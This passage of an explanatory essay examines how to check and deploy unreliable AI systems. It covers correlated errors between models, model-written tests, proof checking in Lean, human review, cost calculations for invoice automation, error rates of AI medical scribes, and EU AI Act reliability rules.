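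Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, measured the difference with lists of acceptable synonyms, like those in the answer key of a vocabulary test. They added two wrong words to some lists and removed two valid words from others, then asked models to correct them. Qwen2.5-14B caught 86% of the wrong words but restored only 15% of the missing ones. The larger Qwen2.5-72B restored 38%, but it also added between five and six unsupported words to each list that had nothing wrong with it. (Some of these may have been real synonyms missing from the reference dictionary.)

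To rule out arguments about synonyms, they repeated the test with a stronger model, GPT-5.1, and a simple rule, such as picking out which of 15 given words contain a double letter. GPT-5.1 caught 94% of the wrong words and 64% of the missing ones, but it also removed words from 64% of the correct lists and added words to 54%. Subtracting these false alarms leaves an advantage of 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for missing ones, and the 9 points could be due to chance.

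Repeated review can therefore make a list look more reliable while its gaps remain. This matters when a model writes the answer key for another system, because any valid answer missing from the key will count as an error. Chen and colleagues found the same tendency in 43,227 items from a real system, where omissions outnumbered wrong inclusions ten to one, although in that study a model classified the errors.

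### When two models make the same mistake

A second model is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, both would accept 2.1%. Disagreement between the models would then expose 57% of the better model's errors instead of 90%.

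Choosing models from different families did very little to reduce shared errors in a test of 15 open models. Gorbett and colleagues used simple formulas to read from each model's internal states whether it treated a claim as true. Using models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%. With another type of formula, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates also mattered, so a more accurate checker from the same family could be better than a less accurate one from another.

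Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues point out that if two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, they must share an error, because both claims can't be true. Depending on the data, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. In the rest, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so neither contradicted itself.

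Errors also tend to overlap more between good models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Those models are now old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

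Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. The panel was therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent judges, by the same formula that gives the effective number of questions in a set of variants.

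Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time, where "wrong" means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people. Some of these verdicts may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people were divided. But a user who saw nine models agree would probably expect a far lower error rate.

### A program

Using a program to check an answer removes random slips, but somebody still has to specify the right calculation. A program that divides the clinic's total recoveries by its total number of patients will return 54% every time, but one that averages the seasonal rates will repeat the model's error and return 70% just as reliably.

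Software is usually checked with unit tests, which catch an extra bracket at once and catch the cashier's greedy method if the inputs include 6. Developers increasingly let models write these tests, which makes the tests unreliable too. Chen and colleagues had four Qwen2.5 models write tests for 164 programming problems. At least 94% of wrong programs failed the tests, but only 19% to 42% of correct ones passed. With reasoning switched off, 36% of correct programs passed GPT-5.1's tests and 44% passed Claude Opus 4.8's. Reasoning clearly improved Claude's tests but not GPT-5.1's.

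Most of the faulty tests ran without crashing but expected the wrong output. The models generally chose useful inputs and then miscalculated what a correct program should return. One simple remedy is to try each set of tests on a program known to be correct and discard any set that rejects it. The remaining tests wrongly rejected at most about 5% of correct programs, though the rate was somewhat higher for programs written by less similar models. For most of the models, however, this meant discarding well over half of the tests. Replacing each wrong expected output with the correct program's output saved many of them, and raised the usable share of Qwen2.5-14B's tests from 21% to 69%. Both methods require a correct program, and someone who already has one may not need another.

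Models do much better when they can state a simple rule as code. When Chen and colleagues asked a very small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to list the words that fitted a given rule, it scored 0.26 on a scale where 1 means no missing or wrong words. When it wrote a short Python program for the same rule and a computer ran it, the score was 0.999. GPT-5.1 nearly closed this gap without a program when it could reason before answering. Models can't use code this way for tasks such as listing every good synonym, because no short rule defines the answer.

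### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker goes further than tests, which cover only the inputs somebody chose. Lean, for example, is a language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A small core program, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, and rejects any step that doesn't, even if it looks plausible.

An automatic checker makes even a very unreliable model useful. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only 1% of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one correct proof in 300 runs is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Without a checker, the user would have 300 proofs and little idea which to believe. With one, the user can discard the failures automatically, so pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs is right, becomes the chance that the user gets a right answer. When every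 run fails, the user gets no proof, which is much easier to notice than a wrong one.

Models like Claude can still make elementary mistakes, so a long proof written with their help would ordinarily deserve a great deal of suspicion. Alpöge worked with Claude on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but once Lean had accepted the proof, readers no longer had to rely on the accuracy of Claude or a human referee for each step.

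They still had to make sure that Lean had checked the right statement. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of a certain function, apart from the negative even numbers, has a real part of exactly one half. A formal version limited to zeros below some fixed height would look very similar, but mathematicians had already confirmed many such cases by computer. Lean would accept a proof of this weaker statement too. People can catch the error by comparing the formal statement with the definition mathematicians already use, which is practical because a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. Lean can also list the axioms a proof depends on, which would reveal an extra assumption.

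Statements about everyday software are harder to check because there is often no agreed definition to compare them with. Suppose a hotel's formal specification sets the number of nights at the departure date minus the arrival date, plus one. A program proved to meet that specification will charge a guest who stays from the 3rd to the 7th for five nights instead of four. Lean's conventions can also cause surprises, because subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a statement about stock levels could be true there but false of the actual stock. For many tasks, such as writing a fair summary of a contract, nobody knows how to write a complete formal statement.

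### A person

A person may know things that aren't in the text. The clinic's manager might remember how badly the autumn went and find 70% too high. People's mistakes may also overlap less with models' mistakes. In the riddle study, people did better on the altered riddles than on the originals, while the models did worse. When Kohli applied the same measure of independence to human annotators, they counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, presumably in groups the same size as the panel of models. That study treated the human majority's answer as correct, which may have favoured the human annotators.

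People often accept plausible errors. In a study published in *Nature* in 2024, Zhou and colleagues compared older models with larger and more heavily trained ones. The newer models avoided fewer questions but gave more sensible-looking wrong answers, and people who checked the answers often overlooked the errors. Those models are long out of date, but the concern remains. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, people may follow incorrect automated advice because they miss the signs of an error or believe the system's judgment is better than their own.

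A more accurate model can also make its reviewers less attentive. In a 2005 visual search experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

Reading a model's answers is a different task, so the size of the effect may differ. If the same figures applied, reducing a model's error rate from 10% to 1% would reduce the errors that got past the reviewer from 1.6% of answers to 0.3%, a factor of about five instead of ten. The reviewer would also read about 143 answers for every error found, compared with 12 before, and might start to skim.

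An organisation can't work out how reliable its whole process is from the model's accuracy alone, a point Zhao makes about any workflow with tools or human review. It also needs to know how many of that model's errors its reviewers catch. A reviewer who finds nine out of ten misspelled names may still miss most wrongly averaged percentages.

The order in which a reviewer checks also matters. A manager who sees the model's figure of 70% first may only confirm that it looks plausible, while one who adds up the patients first will get 54%.

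## Deciding where a brittle system can be used

An organisation that knows how often a system fails, and how many of the failures its checks catch, can estimate what using the system will cost:

expected cost per task = cost of checking + failure rate × share of failures missed × harm of each missed failure

Suppose a company uses a model to draw up 10,000 invoices from its orders, and the model gets 99.5% of them right. That leaves 50 wrong. If a clerk reviews every invoice and catches 60% of the errors, 20 wrong invoices still go out.

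Whether the review is worthwhile depends on what the clerk's time and the errors cost. Say a wrong invoice costs the company €200 on average, and the clerk costs €30 an hour, so a one-minute review costs 50 cents. The expected cost per invoice is then 0.50 + 0.005 × 0.4 × 200, or €0.90, with the review and 0.005 × 200, or €1.00, without it.

The table adds three other options and leaves out the price of the model. In the third row, the clerk reviews only the 2,000 invoices on which the model was least confident, which contain 40 of the 50 errors. In the fourth, a slower review catches every error. In the last, the clerk draws up each invoice by hand in two minutes and gets 0.3% of them wrong.

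| Option | Labour | Wrong invoices sent | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | €0 | 50 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| One-minute review of all | €5,000 | 20 | €4,000 | €9,000 |
| One-minute review of 2,000 | €1,000 | 26 | €5,200 | €6,200 |
| Three-minute review of all | €15,000 | 0 | €0 | €15,000 |
| No model | €10,000 | 30 | €6,000 | €16,000 |

The cheapest option lets more errors through than reviewing everything, and it works only if the model's confidence is reliably higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The three-minute review takes the clerk longer than doing the job by hand.

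A check is worth paying for only if it costs less than the failure rate times the share of failures it catches times the harm each one would cause. For the one-minute review, that product is 60 cents per invoice. If a better model got 99.9% of invoices right, the product would fall to 12 cents, and the company would save money by dropping the review. The true figure would probably be even lower, since people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

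### When errors cluster or can't be undone

The calculation treats the 50 errors as separate events. Suppose instead that the model misapplies one customer's discount, and all 50 errors fall among that customer's 100 invoices. Average accuracy is still 99.5%, but half of this customer's invoices are wrong. The customer might tolerate one mistake but leave after 20, so the harm could be far more than 20 × €200.

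Clustering also changes what the review achieves. If the clerk recognises the discount error once, they can find and correct it in all the customer's invoices. If the discount looks plausible to the clerk, all 50 invoices may go out uncorrected. If the clerk has a 60% chance of recognising the error, the average number of wrong invoices left is still 20, but the actual number will be either 0 or 50.

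Some errors can't be undone. The company can correct a wrong invoice by sending another, but it may never recover a refund paid into a stranger's account. Suppose the model handles 10,000 refunds with the same accuracy, and one error in ten loses €5,000 for good while the rest cost €200 each. The average harm per error rises to €680. Without a review, the errors would cost €34,000 in total. The one-minute review would bring the total down to €18,600. The three-minute review was a waste of money for the invoices, but here it would be the cheapest option, at €15,000.

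Expected cost is a poor guide when a single loss could bankrupt the company. A 1-in-100-million chance of losing €20 million adds only 20 cents to the expected cost of a task, but a company that could not survive that loss should still limit how much the model can pay out.

### Approving an output and acting on it

A person using a model as an assistant approves its output before it takes effect, but automation skips this step. If nothing else checks the output, the share of failures missed in the formula is 100%.

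Rabanser and colleagues argue that this is why programmers could widely adopt coding assistants that were still unreliable. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. A programmer who tries 100 of its suggestions might find all but one of the ten bad ones by running the code. A customer-service chatbot with the same failure rate would give ten customers in 100 a wrong answer that they might act on.

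In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages to a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong information about reduced fares for people travelling to a funeral. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, and the customer bought a full-price ticket. The airline did offer reduced fares, but customers couldn't claim them after the journey. An employee who knew the policy could have corrected that one condition, but no employee saw the answer before the customer did.

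Requiring a person to approve a system's output helps only if that person checks it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes a report that the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government in 2025, which contained apparent AI errors, including references that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court. If a firm signs off a report without looking up its references, it has in effect left them to the AI system.

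Checking can also use up the time the model saves. To check a summary of a contract, a lawyer may have to read the contract, which is most of the work of writing the summary. *AI's Reliability Gap*, in the online magazine arachnemag, cites a 2026 study by Demirer, Yang and Musolff of 100,000 software developers, which found that coding agents increased coding activity by 180% but product releases by only 30%. Checking may account for some of that gap, but planning, testing and limited demand for new software may also contribute.

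The cost of checking an output depends on the task as well as the model. A program can compare every invoice total with the order at almost no cost, so the company could automate that part of the review and have the clerk keep checking the discounts. There is no similarly inexpensive way to check a summary of a contract.

### Near misses in medical notes

AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's notes, have produced some of the best-documented near misses among systems in current use. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, August 2026) reported that the patient organisation Healthwatch England had found wrongly transcribed drugs and diagnoses. Twenty-seven scribes were in use, and none was regulated as a medical device. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, August 2026) described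 a patient who had agreed to AI transcription and then found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter.

These reports show that such errors reach real records, but not how often. Two sets of tests give a better idea. The first appears in the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Officials had tested 20 scribes, all approved for doctors to buy, on two simulated consultations. *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that nine scribes invented information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details. Every scribe had at least one problem. (The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, says that 30% had omissions or incomplete notes, probably because it counted a narrower category.) Two consultations are too few to show how often each product makes errors.

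In a second, much larger test, *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Language models searched the notes for errors. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each important error, and a third settled disagreements. At least one important error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two clinicians who checked separate samples agreed with 32 of the 33 surviving errors they saw.

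Many of these errors would look normal in a medical record. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test consultation in which the clinician suggested a thumb splint, then chose a wrist brace instead. The note recorded that the splint had been applied. Two of the scribes also recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations, presenting what the patient had said as the doctor's observations.

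Access to patient records might have prevented some of the invented names and dates, but none of the scribes had it. If those two kinds of error are not counted, the share of faulty notes falls to 24.8%.

The failure rate also depended heavily on what counted as a failure. When Fox and colleagues had the same model review a sample of possible errors, it confirmed 9.3% of them under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. The share of sampled notes containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. A hospital comparing two suppliers' error rates could therefore choose the worse product if the suppliers counted errors differently.

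### What carries over from aviation

Aviation authorities set target failure rates according to severity. For catastrophic failures, the target is less than one per billion flight hours. Testing alone could never demonstrate this, because the 3/n rule would require three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. So engineers also analyse how each part can fail and add backups that are unlikely to fail together.

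Both methods are harder to use with language models. Nobody can yet trace a model's errors to its parts the way an engineer can trace a fault to a valve, and a second model often makes the same mistakes as the first.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a September 2026 review, nevertheless finds that much of the engineers' approach carries over. It bases any claim of reliability on a definition of failure, a set of operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions. For the company's invoices, failure could mean a wrong customer, amount or date. The conditions might limit the system to euro orders under €5,000 from existing customers. The evidence would come from a test on past orders, then from records of errors in use. If the supplier updated the model, the company would have to repeat the affected tests, because the old results might no longer apply.

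The review also recommends keeping irreversible actions behind a separate control that the AI system can't switch off. For example, a payment system that rejects refunds above €500 enforces the limit even when the model fails to follow a written instruction not to exceed it.

Organisations also need to report failures and investigate their causes. The review uses data on disengagements of self-driving cars in California from December 2017 to November 2019 to show why counting incidents is not enough. A disengagement happens when a car leaves self-driving mode, which is not the same as a crash.

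| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | no clear change |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | down 7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | down 14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | no clear change |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much further. Records of AI incidents usually lack an equivalent of mileage. The OECD, for example, lists the Ontario findings in its incident monitor as *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026). Other users can learn about this kind of failure from the entry, but they can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many notes the scribes wrote.

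Rabanser and colleagues are more cautious about applying the classical definition of reliability, which is the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. They point out that an AI agent may encounter websites, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and may reach the right result in an unsafe way. This objection is strong for a general assistant but much weaker for a system that only draws up invoices, because the company can decide which orders the model receives.

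Some evidence is missing even for narrow systems. According to the review, most studies of agents' failures use simulated tasks or faults that the researchers created, and no one has yet measured the effects of its recommended controls in real use.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written some of these demands into law. *Article 15* of its AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The systems must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", and providers may use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve this.

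These duties apply only to some uses of a language model. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses such as marking exams, sorting job applications, deciding who can get a loan and assisting in robotic surgery. Drawing up ordinary invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

The duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review explains. The current dates are:

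| Type of high-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as employment, education and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2028 |

The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows the official standards can presume it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

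Article 15 sets no maximum failure rate and does not specify how to measure consistency. A provider could declare an accuracy of 99.5% without revealing that all the errors fall on one group of people. The Act leaves such details to standards and benchmarks, so its effect on brittle systems will depend largely on them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identified legal shortcomings in the article's robustness provisions before the amendment.

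Critics also disagree about whether the law requires too little or too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act makes excessive demands on high-risk systems and that the amendment only postpones them. A longer deadline does leave the duties in place, but it may also give the standards bodies time to define "appropriate" in a way that providers can test.

### Deploy now or wait

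Supporters of immediate AI deployment argue that checks and limits can make up for the errors. After the Ontario audit, the consultant Will Falk told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the AI scribes tested were old and that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review". Supporters also say that scribes reduce burnout among doctors, a benefit that a delay would postpone.

Falk's point about age has some merit, since the audit's findings apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025. But Fox and colleagues collected their notes in June and August 2026 and still found errors in almost a third of them. His point about review is harder to assess, because Fox and colleagues examined drafts that doctors hadn't yet corrected. Their figure doesn't show how many errors would remain in the signed notes.

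A fair comparison also has to include the errors doctors make without a scribe. Fox and colleagues describe a study by one supplier that found invented information in 31% of AI notes and 20% of notes written by physicians. They also describe a comparison of 11 scribes with 18 human note-takers in which the AI notes scored lower on every measure of quality. These results suggest that the human notes were better but far from perfect. A hospital would have to weigh the difference against the time saved and how many of the scribe's errors its doctors correct.

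Others want evidence of reliability first. In December 2026, *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care* (Pettigrew and Longhurst, 2026) urged patients to refuse the technology because of its risks. This appeal draws attention to who benefits and who is harmed, which the cost formula leaves out. The doctor saves time, but a wrong drug name may harm the patient. A positive total for the hospital does not make the arrangement fair to a patient who had no say in it.

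Arachnemag argues more broadly that models are too unreliable for businesses to delegate even moderately complex work without expensive checking. In one test of tax work, GPT-5.5 Pro was right 78% of the time on a single run, but right on all five runs only 29% of the time. (The 29% figure equals 0.78⁵, so it may have been calculated from the average rather than measured.) It also cites February 2026 research by Pan and colleagues, which found that 68% of the agents in real use took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

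Those figures are a good reason not to let GPT-5.5 Pro file tax returns by itself. They are weaker evidence about the newer models that have replaced it, and about simpler work such as invoices. Companies would also see short runs if they were already using agents with checks and limits, so the short runs support careful deployment at least as well as they support waiting.

Waiting has a practical drawback too, because tests before release can't reproduce everything that happens in use. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to full use. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports that the Ontario auditor made a similar recommendation for government purchases of AI, calling for minimum passing thresholds and more weight on accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues also warn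 that organisations could use good scores to justify deploying a system too early.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* proposes starting with tasks that a person confirms and allowing irreversible actions only after the controls have worked in practice. The company with the invoices could first run the model on past orders and compare its drafts with the invoices that were sent. It could then let the model draft new invoices for a clerk to approve, and record every correction by customer and type of error. If the records showed few errors, and these weren't concentrated in particular customers or types, the company could send small invoices to existing customers automatically while the clerk continued to approve large ones. It would still need separate evidence before letting the model pay refunds or reorganise its accounts, a kind of edit that even strong models handled badly in DELEGATE-52.
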